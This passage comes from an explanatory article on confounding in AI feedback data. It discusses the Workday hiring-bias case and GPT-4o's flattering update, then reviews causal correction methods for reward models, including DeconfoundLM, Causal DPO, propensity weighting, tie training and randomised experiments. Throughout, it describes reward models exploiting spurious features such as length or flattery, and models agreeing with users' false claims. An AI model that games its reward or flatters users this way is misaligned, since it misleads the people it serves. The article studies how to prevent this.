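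Workday's counter-evidence also has limits. The company argues that the plaintiffs report the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on one of the disputed features and from nearly 500 that had not. This is consistent with the features having no effect, but most applications fail everywhere, so a moderate effect would be hard to detect among people who were nearly always rejected. Employers also chose whether to use the features, and those that did may differ in other ways. Most importantly, a comparison among the plaintiffs includes no similar applicants of another race or age, so it can't show whether the software affected the groups differently.

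Workday also says in the filings that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the discovery data didn't include it, and gave no opinion on causation. Bot Mutiny cautions that these are Workday's arguments, not findings by the court. The arguments also concern three features that two companies built and trained on different data, so a disparity in one would not establish a disparity in the others.

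An investigator might get better evidence by comparing the software's scores for similar applicants of different races, or by running a paired audit on the software. The audits of general-purpose language models described earlier can't substitute for this, because they tested other systems. In May 2026, a magistrate judge refused to make Workday hand over the data from its own bias tests. According to Maatman and colleagues in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*, the judge refused because Workday's lawyers had curated the data and used the results to give legal advice. The judge also found that Workday did not control its customers' applicant data. Some of the customers that received subpoenas had told the plaintiffs to ask Workday.

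### What a single case can establish

One well-documented failure is enough to disprove a general rule. The health-care study shows that an algorithm can produce racial disparities even if it doesn't use race as an input. The GPT-4o update shows that a model can do well in offline tests and A/B tests and still be unfit for release.

Case reports can't show how common such failures are, because the cases that become public are not a random sample. GPT-4o's flattery was conspicuous enough for OpenAI to act within days. If the same update had only made the model slightly too confident, it might have stayed in use. Researchers found the health-care algorithm's bias because they obtained scores and medical records that outsiders seldom see.

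Legal incentives may make the sample of published cases even less representative. Maatman and colleagues advise companies that use AI in hiring to have lawyers direct their bias testing, so that attorney-client privilege continues to protect the results. A company that follows this advice may find a bias and either correct it or leave it in place without anyone outside learning of it. A shortage of published cases is therefore weak evidence that deployed systems are free of the problem.

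## Correcting records that have already been collected

A company with years of logged clicks and votes may want to train on them without first running an experiment. Experiments cost money and can raise ethical problems for some products, such as messages that remind patients to take their medicine. Statisticians have methods for removing confounding from observational data, and researchers have recently adapted several of them to preference training. Each method relies on an assumption about how the records arose.

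### Subtracting what the confounder contributed

DeconfoundLM, the method that Loghmani proposes, treats each recorded outcome as a sum:

outcome = effect of the text + effect of the confounders + noise

The developer estimates the confounders' effect, subtracts it from every outcome and trains the reward model on what is left. In the rental example, a low price raised the booking rate from 30% to 60%, and the word "affordable" had no effect. Subtracting 30 points from the outcome of every cheap listing correctly leaves an average of 30% for titles with and without the word.

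Estimating the price effect is harder if the word itself affects bookings. Suppose it adds 10 points to any listing's booking rate. Because 80% of cheap listings use it and only 10% of expensive ones do, the overall rates become 68% and 31%. An analyst who compares those rates will estimate the price effect at 37 points instead of 30. After the analyst subtracts 37 points for price, the word seems to add only about 5 points instead of 10, because the 37 points already include part of the word's effect.

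An instrumental variable, introduced earlier, can separate the effect of price from the effect of the title. A tax that applies on only one side of a city boundary might work, if it affects bookings only through the price and is unrelated to how owners write their titles. If taxed listings cost $10 more and their booking rate is 2 points lower, each extra dollar lowers the rate by 0.2 points, and the analyst can subtract that effect without knowing anything about the titles.

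Loghmani tested DeconfoundLM in a simulation based on real sports headlines. The outcome was a made-up engagement score, with the headline's sentiment (how positive it sounds) standing in for quality:

outcome = sentiment + 0.1 × popularity + noise

In one version, popularity depended only on which team the headline named, with 1 point for a West Coast team, 2 for a Central team and 3 for an East Coast team, plus noise. In the other version, which Loghmani calls entangled, popularity also fell as sentiment rose:

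popularity = region − 10.5 × sentiment + noise

Substituting the second equation into the first gives sentiment a coefficient of 1 − 1.05 = −0.05. The direct effect of sentiment is 1, but its link with popularity contributes −1.05, so in the raw outcomes cheerful headlines do slightly worse than gloomy ones.

Loghmani trained reward models on several versions of the data, used each to train a small language model, and measured the average sentiment of 3,000 new headlines. Before reinforcement learning, the average was 0.48.

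| What the reward model learned from | Popularity unrelated to sentiment | Entangled |
|---|---|---|
| Raw outcomes | 0.73 | 0.49 |
| Raw outcomes, with popularity in the prompt | 0.80 | 0.49 |
| Raw outcomes, with popularity in the final layer | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| Outcomes corrected by DeconfoundLM | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| True sentiment | 0.92 | 0.92 |

With entangled data, training on raw outcomes barely changed the sentiment but raised the number of headlines that named East Coast teams from 613 to 1,119. With DeconfoundLM, the number was 490. In a later workshop abstract, Loghmani reports that in the entangled case DeconfoundLM scored over 16% higher than several alternatives, including one that separates length from quality inside the reward model.

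Giving the reward model the popularity figure helped surprisingly little. An ordinary regression with accurate columns for sentiment and popularity would give coefficients of 1 and 0.1. But the reward model had no column for sentiment and had to infer it from the words. The popularity figure was an easier source, because anyone who knows the figure and the team can work out the sentiment to within about a tenth of a point. The model could therefore predict outcomes well without learning to read sentiment. This is probably why its scores were negatively correlated with sentiment (about −0.3), although Loghmani doesn't test this explanation.

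The paper doesn't say which instrument it used. The equations suggest the team's region, which changes popularity and affects the outcome in no other way. In that case the estimate is

effect of popularity = (change in outcome per step of region) / (change in popularity per step of region)

which is 0.1 / 1 = 0.1, the right answer. But it is right only if region and sentiment are unrelated. Suppose East Coast teams were having a good season and headlines were 0.1 more cheerful with each step from west to east. Popularity would then change by 1 − 1.05 = −0.05 per step and the outcome by 0.095, so the estimated effect would be −1.9. Subtracting that would leave a coefficient of −20 on sentiment, and the "corrected" reward would strongly favour gloomy headlines. A modest flaw in an instrument can do more damage than the confounding it was meant to remove.

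### Whether popularity is a confounder at all

DeconfoundLM treats popularity as a confounder, but the formula in the entangled simulation computes popularity from the headline's sentiment. Taken literally, this means that sentiment affects popularity, which in turn affects the outcome, so popularity is a mediator. A more cheerful headline would then be less popular, and the total effect of sentiment on the outcome would be −0.05 per point. Raising the average sentiment from 0.49 to 0.85 would lower the outcome by about 0.02. On this reading, the raw outcomes were correct, and DeconfoundLM would have removed a real negative effect of cheerfulness.

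Loghmani explains the equation differently, suggesting that sad events may draw a larger audience to the site. If so, the event causes both the gloomy headline and the larger audience. Rewriting the headline cheerfully wouldn't shrink that audience, so popularity is a confounder and the more cheerful headlines would raise the outcome by about 0.36.

Both stories produce the same data. DeconfoundLM's score of 0.85 shows that it can recover the direct effect of sentiment, an achievement given how badly the other methods did. The score reflects an improvement in engagement only if the second story is true, which the simulation assumes by using sentiment as the measure of success. A real news site might be able to tell which story is true by measuring a topic's popularity the day before publishing the headline, since the headline can't affect that measurement.

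DeconfoundLM also assumes that effects on the outcome are additive. Loghmani argues that this is less restrictive than some other methods' assumption that confounders have no effect on the outcome. On a rental site, for example, price affects bookings, so a method that assumes it doesn't would be no use there.

### Averaging over groups of voters

*Causal DPO* corrects the training loss instead of the outcomes. Le, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Direct Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, start from a standard formula called backdoor adjustment. If U is a recorded confounder, L is the choice, x is the prompt and y₁ and y₂ are the responses, then

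P(L | do(x, y₁, y₂)) = Σ P(L | x, y₁, y₂, u) × P(u)

where the sum runs over every value u of the confounder. This is the calculation that corrected the jargon example from 65% to 40%, and it is valid if U includes every confounder and overlap holds.

They applied the idea to two datasets. In Reddit votes, U is the community where the question appeared, one of 18. In Anthropic's preference data, U is whether the rater's task concerned helpfulness or harmlessness. The algorithm inserts a group's name into the prompt, computes the usual DPO loss for the pair, repeats this for other groups and averages the losses.

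On three small language models, Causal DPO picked the preferred response more often than ordinary DPO in all six comparisons, by 0.8 to 5.9 percentage points. All the accuracies are multiples of 1/256, which suggests a test set of 256 pairs. If so, each accuracy has a margin of error of about 6 points, though comparing methods on the same pairs is somewhat more precise. An AI judge also compared the models' answers with the preferred ones in the data. Causal DPO had the highest win rate in five of the six cases. In the sixth, it won 57.5% of the time, compared with 58.2% for ordinary DPO and 59.9% for another variant.

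A more basic problem is that the published algorithm doesn't seem to carry out the formula. The formula depends on how each group votes, but the algorithm trains on every recorded vote under several group names, with the same winner each time, whichever group actually cast it. Applied to the jargon log, it would train on the same 260 votes once under "expert" and once under "non-expert". The best fit under either name is the uncorrected 65%, so the average of the two is also 65%.

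Matching votes to the right groups would fix this in the jargon example, though the answer would also depend on the groups' true shares. Le and colleagues weight groups equally when there are few, which would make the answer 55%. In the Reddit data, matching would expose a lack of overlap, because a question posted in one community has no votes from the other 17. The reported gains may be real, but they could have come from training on more varied prompts, so they are weak evidence that the method removes confounding.

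### Weighting the feedback that people gave

Most users never rate an answer, and those who do are not typical. Propensity weighting corrects for this by making each rating stand in for similar answers that nobody rated. Let T be 1 if a user gave feedback on an answer and 0 if not, and let e be the propensity, the probability of feedback on an answer of that kind. The training loss becomes

average over all answers of (T / e) × loss

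If e is correct, T / e averages 1 for every kind of answer, so the weighted loss equals, on average, the loss we would get if everybody gave feedback.

Suppose a chatbot gives 500 answers about code and 500 in casual conversation. Users are satisfied with 60% of the code answers and 80% of the casual ones, or 70% overall. They rate 40% of the code answers but only 5% of the casual ones.

| | Answers | Ratings | Positive ratings | Weight | Weighted ratings | Weighted positives |
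|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 500 | 200 | 120 | 2.5 | 500 | 300 |
| Casual | 500 | 25 | 20 | 20 | 500 | 400 |
| Total | 1,000 | 225 | 140 (62%) | | 1,000 | 700 (70%) |

Satisfaction is 62% in the raw ratings, and weighting them restores the correct 70%. The same arithmetic can correct for differences in which users saw which answer. Experts saw the jargon-filled answer 90% of the time, and other users saw it 10% of the time. Dividing each group's votes for that answer by the group's rate gives 144/0.9 + 24/0.1 = 400 of 1,000 users, which matches the earlier 40%.

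In an early use for search engines, *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback* (2016) weights each click on a result by the inverse of a propensity to correct for how results are presented. Hao Wang, Pan and colleagues, in *CausalRM* (March 2026), apply the approach to reward models trained on clicks, copies and upvotes. Their loss has a second component for feedback that doesn't match what the user thought. If users press the wrong button 10% of the time, for example, a true satisfaction rate of 70% shows up as 0.7 × 90% + 0.3 × 10% = 66%. Anyone who knows the error rate can calculate the true rate from the observed one. Wang and colleagues report gains of 49.2% and 32.7% on two safety benchmarks, WildGuardMix and HarmBench.

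Propensity weighting assumes that, among answers of the same recorded kind, whether people give feedback doesn't depend on what they thought of the answer. This is a strong assumption, since Hao Wang and colleagues attribute the bias to people responding when they feel strongly. The weights can account for strong feeling only where the text predicts it. In the example, suppose dissatisfied users rate casual answers twice as often as satisfied ones, 10% of the time instead of 5%. The log then contains 20 positive and 10 negative casual ratings. The measured propensity is 6%, and the weighted estimate of overall satisfaction is 63%, almost as wrong as the raw figure.

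Small propensities make the estimate unstable even when they are correct. Each casual rating above counts for 20 answers, so one user changing their mind moves the estimate by 2 points. At a propensity of one in a thousand, each rating would count for 1,000 answers. If nobody ever rates some kind of answer, overlap fails and there are no ratings of that kind to weight.

A common safeguard, the doubly robust estimator, first predicts the outcome for every answer and then uses the weighted ratings to correct errors in those predictions. It gives the right average if either the predictions or the propensities are right, but may not if both are wrong.

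### When silence is ambiguous

Copying an answer is a sign of approval, but the absence of a copy is ambiguous, since a person may enjoy a joke and have no reason to paste it into a document. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a separate paper with the same lead author, Hao Wang, shows that propensity weighting alone handles this ambiguity badly. The researchers took three datasets with known ratings, simulated which approved answers users would copy, and hid all the other ratings. The table gives R², the share of the variation in the true ratings that each reward model explained.

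| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treating every uncopied answer as disliked | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| Propensity weighting | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.59 |
| Their method, ImplicitRM | 0.31 | 0.52 | 0.79 |

On HelpSteer, weighting made the reward model worse. Correcting for who gives feedback doesn't help much if the method still counts silence as dislike.

ImplicitRM estimates two probabilities for each answer: p, that the user liked it, and q, that the user is in a position to copy a good answer. A copy requires both. If there was no copy, the probability that the user liked the answer anyway is

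p(1 − q) / (1 − pq)

If p, the share of jokes that succeed, is 80% and q, the share of successful jokes that users copy, is 5%, an uncopied joke still has a 79% chance of having succeeded. With p at 60% and q at 40%, as might be the case for code, the chance is 47%. The method trains on these probabilities instead of counting every uncopied response as a failure, then updates them as its estimates improve.

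The paper proves that the resulting loss is unbiased if these probabilities are correct. But the log doesn't determine them, because it records only how often users copy an answer, which is p × q. A copy rate of 4% could mean that users like 80% of such answers and copy 5% of the ones they like, or that they like 5% and copy 80% of those. Swapping the two estimates throughout would fit the log equally well. Something outside the log must therefore have distinguished them in the experiments, perhaps information about answer quality already in the pretrained model. In the main test, that model was already a reward model, though ImplicitRM also did well on ordinary language models. All the feedback was simulated, so it is unknown whether ImplicitRM would do as well on real copying behaviour.

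### Making a reward ignore a named feature

If a developer already suspects length or flattery, a more direct approach is to stop the reward from depending on it. Chaoqi Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, add a penalty to the usual preference loss:

preference loss + λ × MMD(long answers, short answers)

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) measures how different two collections of data are. It is the largest difference between their averages for any function in a broad class, and for a suitable class it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. Here it compares the reward model's internal representations of long and short answers, so a large λ pushes the model towards representations that carry no information about length. Compared with standard training, the method produced models that gave shorter answers, which won more often against a reference, and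 that agreed less with users' false claims.

The aim is counterfactual invariance, meaning that the score wouldn't change if only the length changed. The penalty instead enforces the same distribution of scores for long and short answers. These conditions are not equivalent whenever length is correlated with something people value.

Take the earlier linear example, in which correctness q and length s each have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.6, and the true reward is q. This reward already satisfies counterfactual invariance. But longer answers get higher scores on average, because they are more often correct, so the penalty objects to it. The closest score that has no correlation with length is

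q − 0.6 × s

If two answers are equally correct, the one that is a standard deviation longer now loses 0.6 points. The full-strength penalty has introduced a bias against length into a reward that had none. A weaker penalty would introduce less bias, but a developer who can't measure correctness has no good way to choose its strength. The current reward models described earlier, which scored padded mathematics solutions too low, show that this kind of overcorrection happens, though a length penalty may not have caused it there.

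### Splitting the representation

Another drawback of naming features in advance is that a model may exploit one that nobody thought of. In *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, Yupei Yang and colleagues (2026) try to avoid the need for a list. Their method is also called CausalRM, but it is unrelated to Hao Wang's. It divides the reward model's representation of a text into a "causal" part and a "non-causal" part, and only the causal part can affect the reward.

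Four training objectives shape the division. The causal part has to predict people's choices, and a penalty limits how much information it can hold, so that it keeps only what is useful for this. Together, the two parts must contain enough to reconstruct the original representation, which stops the method from discarding information. Finally, an adversary is trained to predict the choices from the non-causal part, while the representation is adjusted to make it fail. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's adversary was instead trained to predict the rater's aim.

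The paper reports reward models that are more accurate on mathematics and dialogue, and less sensitive to length and sycophancy. Those results are useful, but the training objective does not fully support the word "causal". It sorts features by whether they predict the recorded choices, which spurious features do by definition. If longer answers won more often in the data, the adversary could use any trace of length in the non-causal part, so training would tend to remove length from there and leave it in the part that determines the reward. The limit on information may remove length from the reward if a better predictor makes it redundant, but this favors accurate measures of quality without testing for causation.

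*Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues, 2025) gives conditions under which a split of this kind provably works. Its first theorem covers the case where the developer has a record of the spurious feature, such as length. If the feature varies enough, and varying it changes the distribution of everything connected with it, the method can recover all the hidden factors that are independent of the feature. The split again depends on independence, so thoroughness, which tends to come with length, would fall on the spurious side.

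The second theorem relies on disagreement between raters, so it doesn't require a record of the spurious feature. Suppose two raters' choices depend on correctness and clarity, but one rater is also influenced by length and the other by a friendly tone. The shared factors, correctness and clarity, can be recovered from the ratings if the raters and texts are varied enough and each rater's reward is a weighted sum of hidden factors. They are the right factors to keep if every rater uses all the factors that matter and no spurious factor influences everyone.

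Both conditions can easily fail. If all the raters enjoy flattery, the method will keep it. Ng and colleagues acknowledge that a spurious factor common to all raters is indistinguishable from a true one. If even one rater can't read code and ignores whether it runs, correct code drops out of the shared set. Their experiments focus on the first theorem, where the spurious feature is known, so the more ambitious result rests mainly on the proof.

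### Deciding what to adjust for

All these methods require a person to decide which features or differences count as spurious, even if only by choosing a rule such as "whatever raters disagree about". Recording more variables and adjusting for all of them is not a safe default, because adjusting for a mediator removes part of the effect being measured, as holding referrals constant did in the careers assistant example.

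Adjusting for a common effect can create a correlation where there was none. Suppose a chatbot answers 1,000 users in a warm or a plain tone, chosen by coin toss, and the tone has no effect on upvotes. Half the users are keen on the topic and upvote 80% of the time, and the other half upvote 40% of the time. A user continues the conversation if the tone was warm or they are keen.

| | Warm tone | Plain tone |
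|---|---|---|
| All users | 60% upvote | 60% upvote |
| Users who carried on | 60% upvote | 80% upvote |

The raw comparison gives the right answer. An analyst who controls for engagement by looking only at conversations that continued will wrongly conclude that warmth lowers results by 20 points. This happens because everyone continued after a warm answer, but only keen users continued after a plain one. Continuing is a collider because both tone and keenness affect it.

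Le and colleagues therefore exclude anything that happens after the user sees the responses. That rule prevents the mistake in the table and is easy to follow when the log has accurate timestamps. The analyst still has to know something about how the site works to tell which of the earlier variables are confounders.

Unrecorded confounders remain a difficulty. An instrument can sometimes get around one, but good instruments are rare. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Direct Preference Optimization for Distributionally Robust Generative Recommendation*, try to reconstruct the missing information in systems that recommend products. For example, people buy more medical supplies and more fitness equipment during a lockdown, so a model may learn that an interest in one implies an interest in the other. They found that ordinary DPO led models to recommend popular items even more often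 and unpopular ones even less. Their method sorts the training examples into clusters, treats each cluster as a different environment, and penalises the model for behaving differently between them. It measures the difference with MMD, as Chaoqi Wang and colleagues do.

This improved recommendations by an average of 17.17% across four kinds of change in conditions. The clusters come from the model's own representation of each example, so they can reflect a lockdown only if it changed what people bought. They may also reflect real differences in taste. A cluster of parents and a cluster of students should get different recommendations, and penalizing the difference would make the recommendations worse for both groups.

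## Collecting data in which the cause is set by design

Every statistical correction relies on an assumption about how people came to read and rate what they did. A developer who decides at random who reads and rates what doesn't need that assumption. Experimental assurance means gaining evidence about a system by setting its data or inputs by design, rather than by reading logs. The strength of that evidence depends on what the developer randomises, because randomising a choice removes only the confounders that would have influenced that choice.

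### What to randomise

On the chatbot site described earlier, experts saw more jargon than other users and also liked it more. If the site showed each prompt and pair of responses to randomly chosen users, experts would see no more jargon than anyone else, and the measured preference would be close to the correct 40% instead of 65%. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar call such random allocation across a representative population the gold standard for preference data. But allocating whole texts at random doesn't separate jargon from features that accompany it, such as accuracy. Like paid labelers, users might misread questions they hadn't written, or not care about them.

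To separate the effect of jargon from that of accuracy, the site could write a plain and a technical version of each answer, with the same facts, and choose at random which one a user sees. If users still write their own prompts, this shows how experts react to jargon in answers to the questions experts ask, but not how a beginner would react to jargon in answers to those same questions.

The site could also randomise which model each user gets, much as Chatbot Arena does. This prevents users' tastes from influencing the choice of model, but the models still differ in many ways.

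| Set at random | Confounder removed | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Who reads which prompt and responses | Traits that affect both what people read and what they like | Which of the features that occur together in a text mattered |
| One feature of a response | Other features that usually accompany it | How the same people would react to it in other kinds of prompt |
| Which model a user gets | Traits that lead people to choose a model | Which of the differences between the models mattered |

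None of these designs ensures that researchers measure the right outcome. OpenAI randomised which version of GPT-4o users received in its A/B test, but the test still measured users' approval instead of the benefit to them.

### A small experiment and replayed models

*The Partial Testimony of Logs* (Jin and Syrgkanis, 2026) studies what a developer can learn when users choose their own model. A user who likes concise prose may pick a model known for it and then rate that model highly.

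Suppose two models summarise the news. The terse model writes a short summary 80% of the time, and the detailed model does so 20% of the time. Half the users like brevity and approve of 90% of short summaries and 50% of long ones. The other half like detail and approve of 30% of short summaries and 80% of long ones. In each half, 90% of users choose the model that suits them.

| | Terse model | Detailed model |
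|---|---|---|
| Approval in the log | 78% | 69% |
| Estimate from the log's ratings of short and long summaries | 74% | 73% |
| Approval if everyone used the model | 61% | 64% |

The log ranks the models in the wrong order. The middle row shows that rating the summaries instead of the models doesn't fix this, because most people who read a short summary had chosen the terse model.

The remedy that Jin and Syrgkanis propose adds two sources of data to the log. One is a small experiment that assigns models at random. The other is a replay, in which the developer reruns each model on stored prompts. Let r*(x, m) be the average rating that people in the experiment gave to output m for prompt x. The value of model a for that prompt is then

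q(x, a) = average of r*(x, M) over the outputs M that model a produces for prompt x

and its overall value, μ(a), is the average of q(x, a) over all prompts. In the example, a random group of readers would approve of 60% of short summaries and 65% of long ones, so the terse model's value is 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 65% = 61%.

The theorem has five assumptions:

- The experiment assigns models at random, so the assignment doesn't depend on users' hidden traits.
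- The replay produces each output as often as the model would in live use, and only outputs that people in the experiment could have seen.
- The log and the experiment measure the same outcome, and a user's reaction to a text doesn't depend on which model wrote it. Showing the model's brand name could violate this.
- For a given prompt and model, the output doesn't depend on the user's hidden traits.
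- The prompts in the experiment are representative of the prompts the developer cares about.

The proof has four steps.

1. Among people with the same prompt, random assignment makes the model independent of hidden traits. The output depends only on the prompt, the model and chance, so it is independent of those traits too.
2. People in the experiment who read a given output therefore have the same mix of tastes as everyone else with that prompt. Because their reactions don't depend on which model wrote it, r*(x, m) is also the average rating the output would get if everybody used model a.
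3. The replay shows how often model a produces each output, so averaging r* over the replayed outputs gives q(x, a).
4. Because the experiment's prompts are representative, averaging q(x, a) over them gives μ(a).

The log doesn't appear in any of these steps. Its only use is to make the estimates more precise afterwards.

For models included in the experiment, identification doesn't require the replay, though Jin and Syrgkanis present it as necessary. A developer could average the ratings from the users assigned to each model. The practical benefit of the replay is that it makes the estimates more precise. In an experiment with 20 models and 200 users, only about ten people rate each model, but a rating of one model's summary can also help to score similar summaries by the others. The same reasoning could extend to a new model if its outputs resemble ones that people rated, though the theorem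 as stated doesn't cover that case.

The theorem fails for conversations with several turns, because hidden traits then influence the output. An expert and a beginner may open with the same question but follow up differently, and the model's later answers depend on those follow-ups. Replay also fails, since a stored follow-up responds to one model's answer and may make no sense after another's. Memory between conversations creates a similar problem even in a single turn, unless the stored prompt includes everything the system remembered. In these cases the developer can still run a plain experiment, assigning each user a model for the whole conversation and comparing the average ratings, but without the extra precision.

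### How much the log helps

Jin and Syrgkanis compared six ways of combining the log with the experiment. They measured regret, the difference in score between the best available output for a prompt and the recommended model's output, on a scale from 0 to 1. The main benchmark used 48 news articles, 20 summarising systems and scores from an AI judge. The researchers used these scores to simulate logs and experiments of various sizes, with 30 runs in each of 48 settings.

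| Method | Average rank | Average regret above the best method |
|---|---|---|
| Pool both sources, with weights checked against the experiment | 2.04 | 4.8% |
| Log only | 2.83 | 7.9% |
| Experiment only | 2.90 | 8.8% |
| Log, corrected with the experiment | 3.21 | 7.9% |
| Log, corrected with both sources pooled | 4.40 | 24.0% |
| Experiment, using features learned from the log | 5.62 | 77.6% |

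No method was best in every setting. With 2,000 log records and 20 randomised ratings, pooling had a regret of 0.0128, compared with 0.0170 for the experiment alone. With 200 randomised ratings, the experiment alone was slightly better, at 0.0121. The order also changed when the researchers gave credit almost entirely to summaries that scored near 0.9 or above, and the experiment alone beat pooling by 0.0376 to 0.0423.

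Some of these differences may be noise. The experiment-only method doesn't use the log, so the log's size shouldn't affect it. Yet with 20 randomised ratings, its regret was 0.0170 in the runs with a small log and 0.0140 in those with a large one, a difference almost as large as the advantage of pooling.

The method that came last on summaries did best on part of a second benchmark, which used proposed fixes for software bugs. When the reward depended only on qualities such as the size and focus of the change, the method's regret was 0.0039 lower than the better of two log-based methods. When the reward gave full weight to a working fix, the method's regret was 0.0415 higher. The features it had learned from the log described the form of a change well but poorly predicted whether it worked.

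Using the log alone came second on summaries, which suggests that confounding did little harm in that benchmark. The benchmarks are therefore better evidence about how to reduce noise than about how well the design works when the log is badly confounded. Jin and Syrgkanis advise confirming any deployment decision with a live randomised trial.

### Why a tie leaves the true feature alone

Developers can also design the comparisons they train on. Moya and colleagues propose adding ties, which are pairs of equally good responses that differ only in a spurious feature. They would pick the "winner" of each pair by coin toss.

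Let d_c and d_s be the differences between the two responses in a true feature and a spurious one, and let w_c and w_s be the model's reward weights on those features. The model's reward gap is m = w_c d_c + w_s d_s. Because either response is equally likely to get the winning label, the average loss is

−½ log σ(m) − ½ log σ(−m)

and its slopes are

slope for w_s = ½ tanh(m/2) × d_s

slope for w_c = ½ tanh(m/2) × d_c

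The function tanh has the same sign as its input and is zero only when its input is zero. In a perfect tie d_c is zero, so the slope for the true feature is zero whatever the model has learned. The slope for the spurious feature is zero only when the model gives the two responses equal scores. Until then, each update moves w_s towards zero.

The true feature's weight can still change indirectly, because training on the ordinary pairs readjusts it. In the earlier linear example with a noisy measure of correctness, the model put a weight of 0.37 on length and 0.39 on measured correctness. If ties forced the weight on length to zero, the best weight on measured correctness would rise to 0.50. The model would then predict ordinary choices slightly worse without length as a clue.

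The result holds only if the two responses are equally good. Suppose a developer pads answers to create ties, but the padding also makes them a little more thorough, so that d_s is 1 and d_c is 0.3. A model with the correct weights, 1 on thoroughness and 0 on length, has a reward gap of 0.3. Both slopes are now positive, so training starts to penalise length and undervalue thoroughness. If the ties dominated training, the weights would stop changing only when w_s equalled −0.3 × w_c, where the penalty for length cancels the reward for thoroughness.

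A method called RRM avoids rewriting and doesn't require anyone to name the spurious feature. It pairs two responses that were written for other prompts and labels them a tie, since neither answers the question. But Moya and colleagues point out that the two responses usually differ in true features as well, so their theory doesn't guarantee that such a tie leaves the weights on true features unchanged.

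Another difficulty is that nobody can observe quality perfectly. In a discussion below *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better*, a reader asks what happens if the answers in each pair are equal only in how good they look after careful inspection. According to the reply, ties can't take a model beyond that standard, but they can reduce its reliance on how good an answer looks at a glance and on any other spurious features that differ within the pairs.

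### Choosing which ties to use

A tie has no effect if the model already gives both responses the same reward, so many randomly chosen ties are wasted. In *Selective Tie Learning* (October 2026), Moya and colleagues first train a model on the ordinary pairs, then select the ties with the largest reward gaps in either direction. They prove that, if the spurious differences follow a particular bell-shaped distribution, this method gives the largest expected reduction in spurious reliance, to first order, of any method that uses only these gaps.

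The researchers tested it on a harsher version of the hotel task and on a new task built from real pairs of safe and unsafe chatbot answers. In the new task, the safe answer was always preferred, and in training it usually contained more blue diamond emojis than the unsafe one. Each tie paired a safe answer with a copy of itself without the diamonds. Each model trained on 5,000 ordinary pairs plus ties from a pool of 2,000, and the researchers then tested it on pairs in which the correlation was reversed.

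| Ties added | Hotels, Llama 1B | Emojis, Llama 1B | Hotels, Qwen 4B | Emojis, Qwen 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 chosen at random | 74.6% | 59.3% | 27.2% | 63.4% |
| 500 with the largest gaps | 92.1% | 68.4% | 62.6% | 71.1% |
| All 2,000 | 95.3% | 75.5% | about 82% | about 80% |

Without ties, accuracy on the reversed hotel pairs was 30.5% for the Llama model and 12.7% for the larger Qwen model. The Qwen figures come from a single run, but they are some evidence that larger models don't necessarily rely less on a spurious feature.

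On the emoji task, using the full pool of ties lowered the Llama model's accuracy on pairs like the training pairs from 96.1% to 92.6%, because the model had stopped using a clue that worked on those pairs.

The researchers also tried using ties to further train a model that had finished its ordinary training. On emoji pairs without the correlation, its accuracy rose from 71.1% to 81.7%, but it became more sensitive to the diamonds. The average squared reward gap between an answer with diamonds and the same answer without them rose from 20.7 to 24.7. When they trained a new model with ties from the start, the gap fell to 0.7. A developer who measured only accuracy would have concluded that both models had largely stopped relying on the emojis.

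These ties were easy to make, because deleting an emoji restores the original text exactly. Ties in ordinary data are usually pairs of responses that raters couldn't choose between, and the two may differ in many ways. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) modifies DPO to give ties their own probability. In translation and summarisation, this allowed labelled ties to be added to the training data without the loss of performance that the same pairs otherwise caused.

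### Rewriting an answer and asking people to judge it

Counterfactual rewriting changes one feature of a response and keeps everything else the same, just as paired audits change only the applicant's name. The developer can then label the two versions a tie, which assumes the feature has no value, or ask people which they prefer, which measures how much they value it.

Whether to ask people or impose a tie depends on the feature. Asking people doesn't help against flattery, because flattery does cause approval. A developer who thinks flattery shouldn't count has to impose that judgment, and a tie is one way to do it. With length, the developer may not know how much of people's preference for it is deserved, so it makes sense to ask them.

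To summarise the ratings, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar adapt a measure from political science, the share of people who prefer a response with the feature to one without it, averaged over all combinations of the other features. The analyst must choose the weight of each combination. If 40% of people prefer the longer version of a summary and 70% prefer the longer version of a short story, the overall preference for length is 55% if the two kinds of request get equal weight and 46% if summaries get 80% of the weight. A single figure for the effect of length is therefore hard to interpret without a description of the requests it covers.

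They also recommend spending the comparison budget on cases where the model is least certain which features matter, instead of querying people at random. Their plan depends on language models that can change one feature on demand. Current models may change other features too, as Claude may have done when it lengthened documents for the lawyers' experiment.

### Asking people why

An ordinary preference label contains at most one bit of information, and many explanations fit it. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that has to pick up a box big enough to store toys. In every training comparison, the big box is red and the small one is blue. The person always prefers the big one, but a reward model can predict every choice from colour alone. If the person adds "because it picks up the larger box",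 it is clear that the preference was based on size.

Their method, ReCouPLe, turns the reason into a direction in the space where the model represents robot movements. Let φ be the list of numbers that represents a movement, and u the list that represents the reason. The part of φ that lies along the reason is

φ_reason = [(φ · u) / (u · u)] × u

and the rest is φ − φ_reason. The reward splits into two corresponding parts. Training makes the part along the reason predict the person's choice. In the stricter version of the method, it also penalises any difference between the two movements in the other part, so colour can't explain the choice unless it gets into the direction that represents size.

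The researchers tested this in simulation with a large and a small cube, then swapped the colours. When a reward model learned from camera images of two tasks, its accuracy on picking up the larger cube after the swap was 17% without reasons and 71% with them. Training on four tasks instead of two raised accuracy to 53% without reasons and 96% with them. In a version without images, giving reasons for only a quarter of the comparisons raised accuracy from 54% to 78%. On one of the four tasks without images, however, accuracy after the swap was lower with reasons (86%) than without them (91%).

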